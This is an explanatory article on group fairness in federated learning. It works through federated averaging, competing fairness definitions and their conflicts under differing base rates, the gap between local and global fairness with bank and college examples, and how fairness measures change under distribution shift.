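# Group fairness in federated learning when client data differ and change over time

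## What do group fairness, federated learning and distribution shift mean?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains the model on its own records and sends the updated model to a central server, which merges the versions. Group fairness is a family of statistical requirements on how a model treats demographic groups, such as people of different races, sexes or ages. One requires that two groups receive loans at the same rate; another requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in either group. Distribution shift is a difference between two sets of data that a model handles, most often the data it was trained on and the data it is used on.

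Group fairness, federated learning and distribution shift are connected because clients serve different populations, which change over time. A model can treat groups alike at one hospital or bank and unequally at another. In *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved that fairness at each client does not imply fairness over all clients together, or vice versa.

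*Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven meanings of "fairness" in this field. Several concern the clients rather than the people in their data: whether each client gets a chance to take part, whether rewards match contributions, and whether the model performs equally well at every client (client parity). For *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024) searched for titles that joined "federated" with a word such as "fair" or "bias". Of the 231 works they found, 48 were articles specifically about demographic groups.

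In the hypothetical example used throughout, three banks want a shared model that predicts who will repay a loan. The large bank has records of 90,000 past loans, the middle one 8,000 and the small one 2,000. None may show its records to the others. Each record holds an applicant's features X (income, debts, years in work), a demographic group G, which is either a or b, and an outcome Y, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. The model gives each applicant a score S between 0 and 1, and the bank approves the loan if the score is above a threshold. Approval is the positive prediction, Ŷ = 1.

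### A round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google, with phones in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, widened the definition to cover small federations of organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them, and give banks that jointly train a fraud detector as an example. Training proceeds in rounds:

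1. The server chooses the clients for the round. Among millions of phones it takes a sample of those that are idle and plugged in; three banks would normally all take part.
2. The server sends every chosen client the current model, which is a long list of numbers w.
3. Each bank k improves the model on its own loans. It computes which small change to w would most reduce its prediction errors, makes that change, and repeats this for one or more passes through its records. The result is its own version, wₖ.
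4. The banks send their versions back. The loan records stay where they are.
5. The server replaces w with the weighted average Σₖ (nₖ/n)·wₖ, where nₖ is the number of loans at bank k and n the total. Then the next round begins.

McMahan and colleagues trained two neural networks to recognize digits, each on a different set of 600 images, and then averaged their parameters. The averaged model was bad when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but it did better than either network on the full training set when they had started from the same ones. Step 2 gives all clients the same starting parameters in every round.

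The quantity that the procedure tries to make small is

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n)·Fₖ(w),

where Fₖ(w) is the average loss, a measure of prediction error, over the loans at bank k. The large bank's weight is 0.90, the middle bank's 0.08 and the small bank's 0.02. Suppose a change to the model lowers the loss at the large bank by 0.01, leaves the middle bank where it was and raises the loss at the small bank by 0.30. The objective changes by −0.009 + 0.006, which is a fall, so training favours the change although the small bank loses thirty times as much per loan as the large bank gains.

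This weighting can be defended because it makes f(w) the average loss over all 100,000 loans, each counted once. Fₖ is a sum divided by nₖ, so the nₖ cancels. A single company that held all the records would usually minimise the same average. If each bank takes one step on its full data before averaging, the federated update equals the update on pooled data, but with more local steps the two are no longer equal. The tilt towards large clients therefore comes from counting every loan equally, not from federation.

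Averaging by size can still affect groups differently. Group b's borrowers at the large bank count as much as anyone else there. The borrowers at risk are those whose circumstances are poorly represented in the large bank's records, and if group b banks mostly with the small bank, they are disproportionately from group b. Salazar and colleagues describe this in their survey as one way averaging by size can worsen bias. The problem is hard to detect from the server, which has no access to the loans or to borrowers' group membership.

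### What each definition of group fairness is meant to catch

*Demographic parity* asks for equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ=1 | G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=b).

Demographic parity detects exclusion. If 70% of group a gets loans and 40% of group b does, the gap is 30 points whatever the reason for it. Ignoring the reason is useful when the repayment records themselves may reflect past discrimination. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to the measure. A bank could pass the test by choosing applicants carefully from group a and carelessly from group b, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail.

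Their own proposal looks at people whose outcomes are alike. *Equal opportunity* requires the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of repayers whom the model approves:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, G=b).

The harm here is that lenders refuse creditworthy people because of their group. Hardt and colleagues illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Black people who did not default were much less likely to clear a cutoff score of 620 than white or Asian people who did not default, even though the cutoff was the same for everyone.

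*Equalized odds* adds a second equation, for the false positive rate (FPR), the share of defaulters whom the model approves:

P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=a) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, G=b).

In lending, requiring equal false positive rates guards against being more lenient towards one group's applicants who would default. When a positive prediction burdens the person it describes, the false positive rate is often the main concern. For example, a court's risk tool that labels people "high risk" does the most harm to those who would not have reoffended.

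*Predictive parity* turns the condition around. It starts from the people the model approved and asks how many repay, a share known as the positive predictive value (PPV):

P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, G=a) = P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, G=b).

Without it, an approval implies a different chance of repayment for each group. If approved borrowers from group b default more often than other approved borrowers, a loan officer has a reason to second-guess the model's approvals of applicants from group b.

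*Calibration within groups* makes a similar demand of the score. For every score s and every group g,

P(Y=1 | S=s, G=g) = s.

In both group a and group b, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 should repay. A score does harm if it understates one group's risk, or if it overstates that risk, so that the group's members pay more for credit than their record justifies.

A model can be calibrated without having predictive parity. Suppose the bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and approved applicants score either 0.9 or 0.6. The score is 0.9 for 80% of approved applicants in group a but only 20% in group b. With perfect calibration, 84% of group a's approved borrowers repay, compared with 66% of group b's. Chouldechova (2017) makes the general point in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a threshold treats everyone above it the same, although the groups' scores may be distributed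 differently above it.

Papers also use "calibration" for different metrics. Wang and colleagues' "Well-Calibration" compares P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1) between groups, which is predictive parity. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) describes its calibration metric as the match between predicted probabilities and outcomes, but then interprets a low value as positive predictions being equally reliable across groups. Chouldechova's calibration requires only that a score of s correspond to the same repayment rate in both groups, and that rate need not be s. Comparing federated methods that "improve calibration" therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

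*Minimax group fairness* does not compare groups with each other at all. It picks the model h whose worst group loss is smallest:

minimise over h: max over g of L(h, g),

where L(h, g) is the average loss in group g. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, argue for it from a defect of equality. If group b is harder to predict, the way to equal error rates may be to make the model worse for group a. Say the best attainable error for group b is 20%. An equal-error model has 20% in both groups, while a minimax model may have 12% for a and 20% for b. Nobody is worse off under the second, and a minimax solution never gives any group a higher error than the equal-error solution does. Their case is strongest where nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged, as in predicting which children are at risk of harm. It is weaker for loans if the groups compete for a fixed pot of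 credit, since there a lead of eight points may itself do damage.

Their algorithm first weights groups by size and fits a model, then raises each group's weight according to its loss and fits again. The final model draws at random from all the fitted models. Federated averaging, by contrast, weights clients by size throughout.

All the definitions except minimax fairness, which allows any loss, use only group, outcome and prediction or score. This makes them easy to check but limits what they can show. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics. In one, the best score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which differs between the groups and directly determines repayment. No test of this type can distinguish the two situations, though many people would judge them differently.

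### Why the definitions conflict when base rates differ

A group's base rate p is the share of its members who would repay. Take N applicants from one group. Of these, p·N would repay and (1−p)·N would default. The model approves TPR·p·N of the repayers and FPR·(1−p)·N of the defaulters. The share of repayers among the approved is therefore

PPV = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1−p)).

Three of these quantities describe the model's performance and the fourth describes the population. Suppose the base rate is 80% in group a and 50% in group b, and a model satisfies equalized odds with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 applicants from group a, the bank approves 720 repayers and 40 defaulters, so the PPV is 94.7%. Out of 1,000 from group b, it approves 450 repayers and 100 defaulters, so the PPV is 81.8%. The PPVs differ by 13 percentage points, so the model violates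 predictive parity even though its error rates are the same in both groups.

If the bank makes the PPV 90% in both groups, it must approve different shares of repayers or defaulters in each. If it still approves 90% of repayers in each group, it must approve 80 of group a's 200 defaulters and 50 of group b's 500, so the false positive rates are 40% and 10%. If it instead holds the false positive rate at 10% in both groups, it can approve only 180 of group a's 800 repayers (22.5%), compared with 90% in group b.

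Rewriting the identity as odds shows that no cleverer model escapes:

PPV/(1−PPV) = (TPR/FPR) · p/(1−p).

With equal error rates, the first factor on the right is the same for both groups, so the PPVs can be equal only if the base rates are, except in extreme cases such as a model that never approves a defaulter. Different base rates also put demographic parity in conflict with equalized odds. The approval rate is TPR·p + FPR·(1−p), so under equalized odds the gap in approval rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, here 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percentage points.

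Chouldechova derived a rearranged form of the identity to settle a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk far more often than white ones. The tool's maker answered that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true in the data, which covered 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white ones. Because these rates differ, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates.

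The conflict between fairness criteria also applies to risk scores before any threshold is set. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, repayers have the same average score in both groups, and so do defaulters. The last two resemble equalized odds. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

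The reason is that calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its base rate p. Let u be the average score of repayers and v that of defaulters. Then p·u + (1−p)·v = p, which rearranges to p·(1 − u + v) = v. If two groups share u and v but differ in p, both sides must be zero, so v = 0 and u = 1, which means the score is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

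The two results show that the choice of definition matters more the further apart the base rates are, but they don't show which definition to give up. Base rates vary from bank to bank and from year to year.

### Differences between places and changes over time

The joint distribution of group, features and outcome splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y, G) = P(G) · P(X | G) · P(Y | X, G)

P(X, Y, G) = P(G) · P(Y | G) · P(X | Y, G).

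The common types of distribution shift differ in which factor of the data distribution changes. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift and label shift this way, conditioning on group throughout. These definitions suit questions of fairness better than older ones that leave out the group.

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | At the banks |
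|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X ∣ G) | P(Y ∣ X, G) | Incomes in group b rise; people on a given income repay as before |
| Label shift | P(Y ∣ G), the base rate | P(X ∣ Y, G) | More applicants never mean to repay; their files look like those of earlier defaulters |
| Concept drift | P(Y ∣ X, G) | Nothing in particular | Rents rise, and an income that used to support a loan no longer does |
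| Change in group proportions | P(G) | P(X, Y ∣ G) | A bank opens branches where group b lives, and b grows from 10% to 40% of applicants |

Label shift is most plausible when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In lending, features such as income mostly influence the outcome, repayment, so covariate shift and concept drift are more plausible.

Base rates can change without label shift in this strict sense. Suppose 90% of high earners and 50% of low earners in group b repay. If the share of high earners rises from 50% to 75%, the group's base rate rises from 70% to 80% through covariate shift alone. A change in group proportions can also look like concept drift if the bank doesn't record group membership. Suppose middle-income applicants repay at 90% in group a and 70% in group b. If group b's share of these applicants grows from 10% to 50%, the bank sees their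 overall repayment rate fall from 88% to 80%, even though neither group's rate has changed.

Terms vary here too. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls a change in group proportions "demographic shift" and a change in how outcome and group are related "dependence shift". Avent and colleagues use "concept drift" for a difference in P(X | Y) between clients and "concept shift" for a difference in P(Y | X). In *Unveiling Group-Specific Distributed Concept Drift* (2024), Salazar, Gama and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution over time and "real" drift for a change in P(Y | X). The table's usage matches their "real" drift.

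Avent and colleagues classified differences between clients using categories from the literature on mismatched training and test data. The categories carry over because the mathematics is the same whatever separates the two distributions. For example, comparing two banks' data from the same year measures heterogeneity, while comparing one bank's data from two years measures change over time. Either comparison can reveal a covariate shift or a difference in base rates. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) applies the same vocabulary to a third comparison, between demographic groups within one population. In those terms, the conflict over base rates arises when the outcome's distribution differs between groups.

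The parallel has a practical limit. Training can use data from every bank in the federation, which exposes the model to the differences between them, but it cannot use data from next year's applicants.

Data can also differ between clients and change over time at once. Salazar and colleagues describe a lender whose branches serve different communities. At one branch, the relation between features and repayment changes for applicants from a marginalised group but not for others, which is group-specific drift. The same change may happen at another branch a year later, or never. In the meantime, the two branches differ only because one has already changed, and both have to use a single average of their models.

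## Can a model be fair at every client and unfair overall?

A model can be fair at every client and unfair overall. Wang and colleagues give the example of a college with two departments, each a client. Each department admits women and men at equal rates.

| | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Department B | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
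| Whole college | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

Demographic parity holds exactly in each department but fails by 48 percentage points across the college. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of a dataset disappears or reverses in the whole. Even one model shared by all the departments could produce these numbers if applicants to department A tend to have weaker records.

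The gap comes from the weights. A group's rate over all clients is a weighted mean of its rates at the separate clients. Let r(k,g) be the approval rate of group g at client k, and let π(k|g) be the share of group g's members who are at client k. Then the group's global rate is

R(g) = Σₖ π(k|g) · r(k,g).

For women this is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%, and for men it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80% = 74%. Both means combine the same two rates, 20% and 80%, but most women are in the department with the low rate and most men in the one with the high rate. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's and regrouping gives

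R(a) − R(b) = Σₖ π(k|a) · [r(k,a) − r(k,b)] + Σₖ [π(k|a) − π(k|b)] · r(k,b).

The first sum is an average of the local gaps. The second sum, the composition term, is zero if the two groups are spread over the clients in the same proportions, or if every client approves group b at the same rate. In the college example, the first sum is zero, and the composition term accounts for the whole 48-point gap.

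Gaps at individual clients can also cancel out overall. Suppose two banks each have 100 applicants from each group. One approves 70 from group a and 30 from group b, and the other approves 30 from group a and 70 from group b. Each bank has a gap of 40 percentage points, but together they approve 100 of the 200 applicants from each group.

A local gap can nearly disappear from the global figure even when no other client has an opposite gap to cancel it. In the three-bank example, suppose group b makes up the same share of the records at every bank and only the small bank has a gap, of 50 points. That bank holds 2% of the records, so the global gap is one point.

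The same arithmetic applies to equal opportunity, but the averages are taken over qualified people only, so the result can differ from that for demographic parity. Suppose 20% of the applicants to department A and 80% of the applicants to department B are qualified, among women and men alike, and a perfect model admits exactly those people. The true positive rate is then 100% for both sexes in each department, and therefore 100% overall regardless of the weights. The model satisfies equal opportunity in each department and overall, but fails global demographic parity by 48 points. When groups are unevenly spread across clients, different base rates are enough to make a model satisfy demographic parity at every client but not overall, whereas the same can happen with equal opportunity only if the model's true positive rate varies between clients.

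### How far apart the two levels can be

Wang and colleagues prove their results for any measure that compares a ratio in one group with the same ratio in the other:

gap = | N(a)/D(a) − N(b)/D(b) |.

For demographic parity, N is the number of a group's members the model approved, and D is the number of all its members. For equal opportunity, N is the number of approved members who repay, and D is the number of all members who repay. For predictive parity, N is the same as for equal opportunity, but D is the number of all members the model approved.

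For every such measure, all the local gaps can be zero while the global gap is arbitrarily close to 100 points. This happens when one client has nearly all of group a and approves everyone, while the others have nearly all of group b and approve no one, so every client treats its groups alike. Any average of zeros is zero, so no fixed weighted average of the local gaps can give the global one. The local gaps can also be 100 points while the global gap is zero, if clients that hold half the data approve only group a and the rest approve only group b.

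In another theorem, Wang and colleagues state that the global gap stays at zero, whatever the clients' sizes, if and only if all clients approve both groups at one common rate. A common rate is sufficient but not necessary. If each department had as many women as men, department A could admit 20% of each and department B 80% of each, and the college would have no gap whatever the departments' sizes. Their algebra requires only that each client have no gap of its own and that any two clients share either an approval rate or a ratio of group a to group b.

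When clients are similar, small local gaps do guarantee a small global one. The guarantee uses a heterogeneity coefficient:

β = maxₖ | [Dₖ(a)/Dₖ(b)] / [D(a)/D(b)] − 1 |,

where Dₖ is the denominator at client k and D is the denominator over all clients. For demographic parity, the coefficient measures how far the ratio of group a to group b at the most unusual client departs from the overall ratio. If no local gap exceeds α, the global gap is at most α + β.

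Department A has nine women for every man, and the college as a whole has one for every man, so the coefficient β is 9/1 − 1 = 8. The theorem therefore limits the college's gap to 800 percentage points, which is no restriction because a gap cannot exceed 100. The bound is uninformative once β reaches 1, which happens when one client has twice the overall ratio. It is useful when clients have nearly the same ratio. If one department had 52 women to 48 men and the other had 48 women to 52 men, β would be about 0.083, and two departments without gaps could produce a college gap of at most 8.3 points.

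The formula for R(a) − R(b) gives a tighter limit. Let D* be the share of one group that would have to change clients for both groups to be distributed across clients in the same proportions. The composition term cannot exceed D* times the difference between the highest and lowest local approval rates. In the college, 80% of the women would have to move and the rates differ by 60 points, so the limit is 48 points, which equals the actual gap. Even if the approval rates are unknown, the composition term is at most D*, which is never more than half of β. For departments split 52 to 48, the limit is 4 points.

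### Why predictive parity is harder to handle

Wang and colleagues call a measure "proper" if its denominators do not depend on the model. Demographic parity and equal opportunity are proper because their denominators, the number of applicants in a group and the number who repay, come from the data. Predictive parity is not, because its denominator is the number of people the model approves. A federation can therefore calculate the weights β for the first two measures before training begins, but for predictive parity these weights change whenever the model does.

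For example, two banks each have 100 applicants from group a and 100 from group b. The first bank approves 80 from group a and 20 from group b, and 90% of the approved borrowers in each group repay. The second approves 20 from group a and 80 from group b, and 60% in each group repay. Predictive parity holds at both banks, but overall, 84 of the 100 approved borrowers from group a repay, compared with 66 of the 100 from group b. Balancing the groups across clients removes the composition term for demographic parity, but it does not prevent this 18-point gap, because the model distributes each group's approvals unevenly between the banks.

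The distinction matters more for training than for auditing. For a proper measure, the global gap is the sum of the clients' contributions if each client divides by the global group totals instead of its own. In the college, department A contributes 18/100 − 2/100, or +16 points in women's favour, and department B contributes 8/100 − 72/100, or −64 points, for a total of −48. These contributions differ from the local gaps, which are both zero. The denominators stay fixed as the model changes, so each client can calculate how a model change would alter its own contribution. FedGFT, Wang and colleagues' proposed training method, relies on this.

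Once the model is fixed, the server can compute all three measures, including predictive parity, from counts. Each client reports, for each group, how many people applied, how many repaid, how many the model approved, and how many of those approved repaid. The server adds these counts across clients and divides the totals to get each group's rates.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

The theorems of Wang and colleagues establish that the levels can disagree. Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, divide disparity into a part that the two levels share and parts that belong to only one of them. They measure it with mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. With G for a person's group, Ŷ for the prediction and K for the client, global disparity is

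I(G; Ŷ) = Σ P(g,ŷ) · log₂ [ P(g,ŷ) / (P(g)·P(ŷ)) ].

Global disparity, I(G; Ŷ), is zero exactly when global demographic parity holds. Local disparity, I(G; Ŷ | K), is the same quantity calculated within each client and averaged in proportion to the clients' data. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds at every client. Because it is an average, it can be low even when a small client has a large disparity. If groups a and b were equal in number at the small bank, and the bank approved all of group a and none of group b, its disparity would be 1 bit but would add only 0.02 bits to the average over the three banks.

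Hamman and Dutta then use partial information decomposition, a branch of information theory that separates what two variables reveal about a third:

I(G; Ŷ) = unique + redundant

I(G; Ŷ | K) = unique + masked.

None of the three terms can be negative. The unique disparity is the smallest local disparity that any pattern of approvals at the individual clients could produce without changing how often the model approves each group overall or how the groups are spread over the clients. Subtracting it from the global disparity gives the redundant disparity, and subtracting it from the model's actual local disparity gives the masked disparity.

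Each of their three examples isolates one term. All involve two clients and equal numbers of men and women applying for loans. Hamman (2023) describes the examples in words in a summary with the same title.

| Where the applicants are | Whom the model approves | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women evenly spread | All men, no women | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
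| One client 90% women, the other 90% men | Everyone at the first client, no one at the second | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Men and women evenly spread | Only men at one client, only women at the other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the redundant disparity example, the model approves 90% of women and 10% of men overall. Knowing the decision reduces the uncertainty about a person's sex from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the disparity is 0.53 bits. It is called redundant because knowing the person's client gives the same information about their sex. The college example has the same 90-to-10 split but a smaller global disparity of 0.17 bits, all of it redundant because the local disparity is zero.

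In the masked disparity case, the model approves half of all men and half of all women, so global disparity is zero. Its two parts, the unique and redundant terms, cannot be negative, so they are zero too. Local disparity is one bit, because anyone who knows both the client and the decision knows the applicant's sex. Since the other terms are zero, that whole bit is masked disparity.

The limit theorems follow from the two equations. If redundant disparity is above zero, the model is globally unfair even if every client has reached local parity. If masked disparity is above zero, the model is locally unfair even if it has reached global parity. Removing all local disparity removes global disparity exactly when the redundant term is zero, and that term is guaranteed to be zero if all clients have the same group proportions.

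The proof of this condition also gives an upper limit on redundant disparity that a server can calculate from group counts alone. The limit is I(G; K), the information that a person's client provides about their group, which is 0.53 bits for a 90-to-10 split. A locally fair model can reach this limit, as the example of redundant disparity shows. This result also limits the college's gap, which β did not.

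Hamman and Dutta also state that local disparity is below global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. Under the equations, however, local disparity is below global disparity whenever masked disparity is smaller than redundant disparity, so masked disparity need not be zero. When it is zero, local disparity is either below global disparity or equal to it.

### What happened with census and court data

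Hamman and Dutta tested the decomposition on Adult, a 1994 US census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the people in it are women. The researchers divided the data between two clients in three ways and trained a small neural network with federated averaging. Then they repeated the training with a penalty at each client for violating demographic parity on that client's own data.

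| Division of the data | Local disparity, no penalty | Local disparity, with penalty | Global disparity, no penalty | Global disparity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0359 | 0.0062 | 0.0359 | 0.0062 |
| Mostly women at one client, mostly men at the other | 0.0014 | 0.0110 | 0.0431 | 0.0626 |
| High-earning men and low-earning women mostly at one client, the rest mostly at the other | 0.1761 | 0.0935 | 0.0317 | 0.0418 |

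The values are in bits, and even a small value can reflect a large gap between groups. A disparity of 0.036 bits is roughly what results if a model predicts a high income for 26% of men and 8% of women.

With a random division, all of the disparity was unique, and the local penalty removed most of both the local and global disparity. With the sexes mostly separated, nearly all of the disparity was redundant. Local disparity was already close to zero, and the penalty raised global disparity by almost half. In the last division, which Hamman and Dutta designed to produce masked disparity, the penalty nearly halved local disparity, while global disparity rose by about a third. They describe the results for both uneven divisions as a worsening, which is too harsh for the last one if the aim is local fairness. They report a single value for each setting, so a change as small as the one from 0.0014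 to 0.0110 may be partly due to chance.

*Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024) found that applying a fairness penalty at every client left the global model unfair, and that training for global fairness left individual clients with biased predictions.

Hamman and Dutta's other results are a reason to interpret the three terms cautiously. In another series of runs, they used two clients of equal size and varied only the share of women at each. When women were 10% of one client and about 56% of the other, global disparity was 0.034 bits and local disparity was 0.026. The unique term was zero, so by the decomposition all of the global disparity was redundant and all of the local disparity was masked. That appears to mean that the global and local disparities had no component in common.

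They did not disagree in the ordinary sense. For any model,

I(G; Ŷ) − I(G; Ŷ | K) = I(Ŷ; K) − I(Ŷ; K | G).

The left side is 0.008 bits here. Hamman and Dutta report that I(Ŷ; K), the information that the client reveals about the prediction, is also 0.008 bits. The last term must then be zero to within rounding, so the model predicted high incomes for the same share of men at both clients, and likewise for women. The gap between the sexes, in percentage points, was therefore the same at each client as overall. The decomposition classed the disparity as redundant and masked because a different pattern of predictions could have produced the same overall rates without local gaps. Its terms describe what is possible given the overall rates and the spread of the groups across clients. Comparing approval rates directly is a better way to find out whether a particular model's local and global gaps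 differ.

The division in the last row of the table is also artificial, since it assigns people to clients by sex and outcome together. A similar division would arise if one bank attracted well-qualified men and poorly qualified women while its competitor attracted the reverse. Hamman and Dutta acknowledge that such a strong pattern may not always occur in practice.

Uneven composition is easier to imagine without such an exact reversal. In *Federated Measurement of Demographic Disparities from Quantile Sketches*, Charpentier, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2026) divided the records of 6,150 defendants scored by the court risk tool COMPAS among five simulated clients. The share of African American defendants ranged from 43% to 75% across the clients. The average scores of African American and white defendants differed by 1.64 points in the pooled data, but by only 0.45 to 1.10 points within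 each client.

Every local audit would therefore have found a smaller disparity than the one in the whole population. When the formula for R(a) − R(b) is applied to average scores, weighting each client's difference by its share of the African American defendants gives 0.82 points, if the same group has the higher average at every client. About half of the pooled difference thus lies within clients, and the other half comes from how the simulation distributed defendants among them.

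### Which level should count

One argument for local fairness is that people usually encounter the model through a single client. An applicant, for example, deals with one bank. In the example of masked disparity, a woman whose bank approves only men gains nothing when the other bank approves women, even though those approvals bring the global gap to zero. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (2021) accordingly sets a separate disparity limit for each client. Hamman and Dutta cite it in support of local fairness because the model is used at the clients. A client can also measure and answer for its local gap on its own.

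*FairFed* (2021) takes the opposite view and calls global fairness the "end-goal" of fair federated learning. Charpentier and colleagues give two reasons to focus on it. Regulators want guarantees about the system as a whole, and sorting people among clients can make local parity meaningless. In their simplest example, everyone with a score below zero goes to one client, everyone with a score above zero goes to the other, and the model approves people with scores above zero. The first client approves no one and the second approves everyone, so both satisfy demographic parity however unequal the groups' approval rates are overall. A lender could achieve the same result by sending its riskier applicants to a subsidiary. Wang and colleagues point out that when a client has members of only one group, its local gap is undefined, while the global gap remains well defined.

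Whether an overall gap is unfair depends largely on why the groups are at different clients. If men and women prefer different departments, the college's 48-point gap may reflect those preferences and the number of places in each department. If branch locations, referrals or earlier refusals steer group b towards a bank that approves few people, the steering may be part of the discrimination, and comparing people only within each bank hides it. Charpentier and colleagues mention referral patterns and access to care as processes that allocate groups in this way. Distinguishing preference from steering requires evidence about how people came to be at each client, in addition to the approval rates.

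The two levels also differ in who can close a gap. A bank can remove its local gap by changing its own decisions, but a bank in the position of the college's departments cannot remove the composition term without changing its approval rate or giving up local parity. The banks would have to bring their approval rates closer together or change which customers they serve, which calls for coordination by the federation or a regulator.

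*LoGoFair* (2025) defines both local and global fairness, as separate criteria for the same system. *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* (2025) argues that different applications need different criteria. There is a good case for checking both in lending, because the local gap concerns how a bank treats its applicants and the global gap concerns whether a group can get credit at all. Meeting both criteria can reduce accuracy, particularly when repayment rates differ between banks.

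## Which fairness measures keep their value when the data distribution changes?

No measure of group fairness keeps its value under every distribution shift. Each measure depends on only part of the joint distribution of group, features and outcome, so it changes only when that part does. A bank that knows what kind of shift to expect can therefore predict which of the fairness gaps it measured this year will stay the same at another bank or among next year's applicants.

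This section assumes that the model and its threshold stay fixed. The same mathematics then applies to federated models and models trained on pooled data, but all the experiments described here used centrally trained models.

### Conditions that keep a gap the same

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) collects three conditions under which a property of a fixed model carries over from one environment to another. Let E be the environment (a client or a date), V the model's inputs, and G the group. The symbol ⊥ means independence, so V ⊥ E ∣ G means that within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in every environment.

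| Condition | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| V ⊥ E ∣ G | The demographic parity gap |
| V ⊥ E ∣ Y, G | The equalized odds gap |
| Y ⊥ E ∣ V | The error rate among people with the same inputs |

The proofs are short. Let f(v) be 1 if the model approves a person with inputs v, and 0 if not. For demographic parity,

P(Ŷ=1 ∣ G=g, E=e) = Σᵥ f(v) · P(v ∣ g, e)

= Σᵥ f(v) · P(v ∣ g), by the first condition.

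The last line does not contain e, so each group's approval rate is the same in every environment, and so is the gap. For equalized odds, the outcome y joins the group:

P(Ŷ=1 ∣ Y=y, G=g, E=e) = Σᵥ f(v) · P(v ∣ y, g, e)

= Σᵥ f(v) · P(v ∣ y, g), by the second condition.

The third condition fixes the error rate for each kind of applicant, but not the average across all applicants. A bank's average error rate will still rise if it starts to attract more applicants of a kind whose outcomes are hard to predict.

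All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A gap also stays the same if both groups' rates happen to change by the same amount, or if the only inputs that change are ones the model ignores.

### When only base rates change

Label shift, in which P(X ∣ Y, G) stays fixed, is exactly the case that the equalized odds condition covers. Suppose the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, and half of each group repays. Then group b's base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while its repayers still resemble earlier repayers and its defaulters resemble earlier defaulters. For every 1,000 applicants from group b, the figures are:

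| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 100 of 500 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Approval rate | 50% | 32% |
| PPV | 80% | 50% |

Group a has not changed, so equalized odds still holds. The demographic parity gap has grown from zero to 18 percentage points and the predictive parity gap from zero to 30.

Calibration fails as well. The odds of repayment in group b have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4, so by Bayes' rule the odds at every score in that group have also fallen by a factor of four. A score of 0.8 used to mean odds of 4:1 but now means 1:1, so only half of the people with that score repay. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses Bayes' rule to correct scores separately for each group, and estimates the new base rates from applicants whose outcomes are still unknown.

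Asiaee and Aryan also worked out when the other measures keep their value under label shift. A group's approval rate is a linear function of its base rate, with slope TPR − FPR. In the example the slope is 0.6, so a 30-point fall in the base rate lowers the approval rate by 18 points. The better the model separates repayers from defaulters, the steeper the slope. Demographic parity can hold before and after the shift only if the change in base rate times the slope is the same for both groups. If only one group's base rate changes, parity can hold only if the model approves that group's repayers and defaulters at the same rate.

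They remark that demographic parity also continues to hold if base rates change in the same proportion in both groups, but this does not follow from their theorem. Suppose group a has a base rate of 0.8, a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10%, while group b has a base rate of 0.4, a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 26%. The model approves 50% of each group. If both base rates halve and the TPRs and FPRs stay the same, it approves 30% of group a and 38% of group b.

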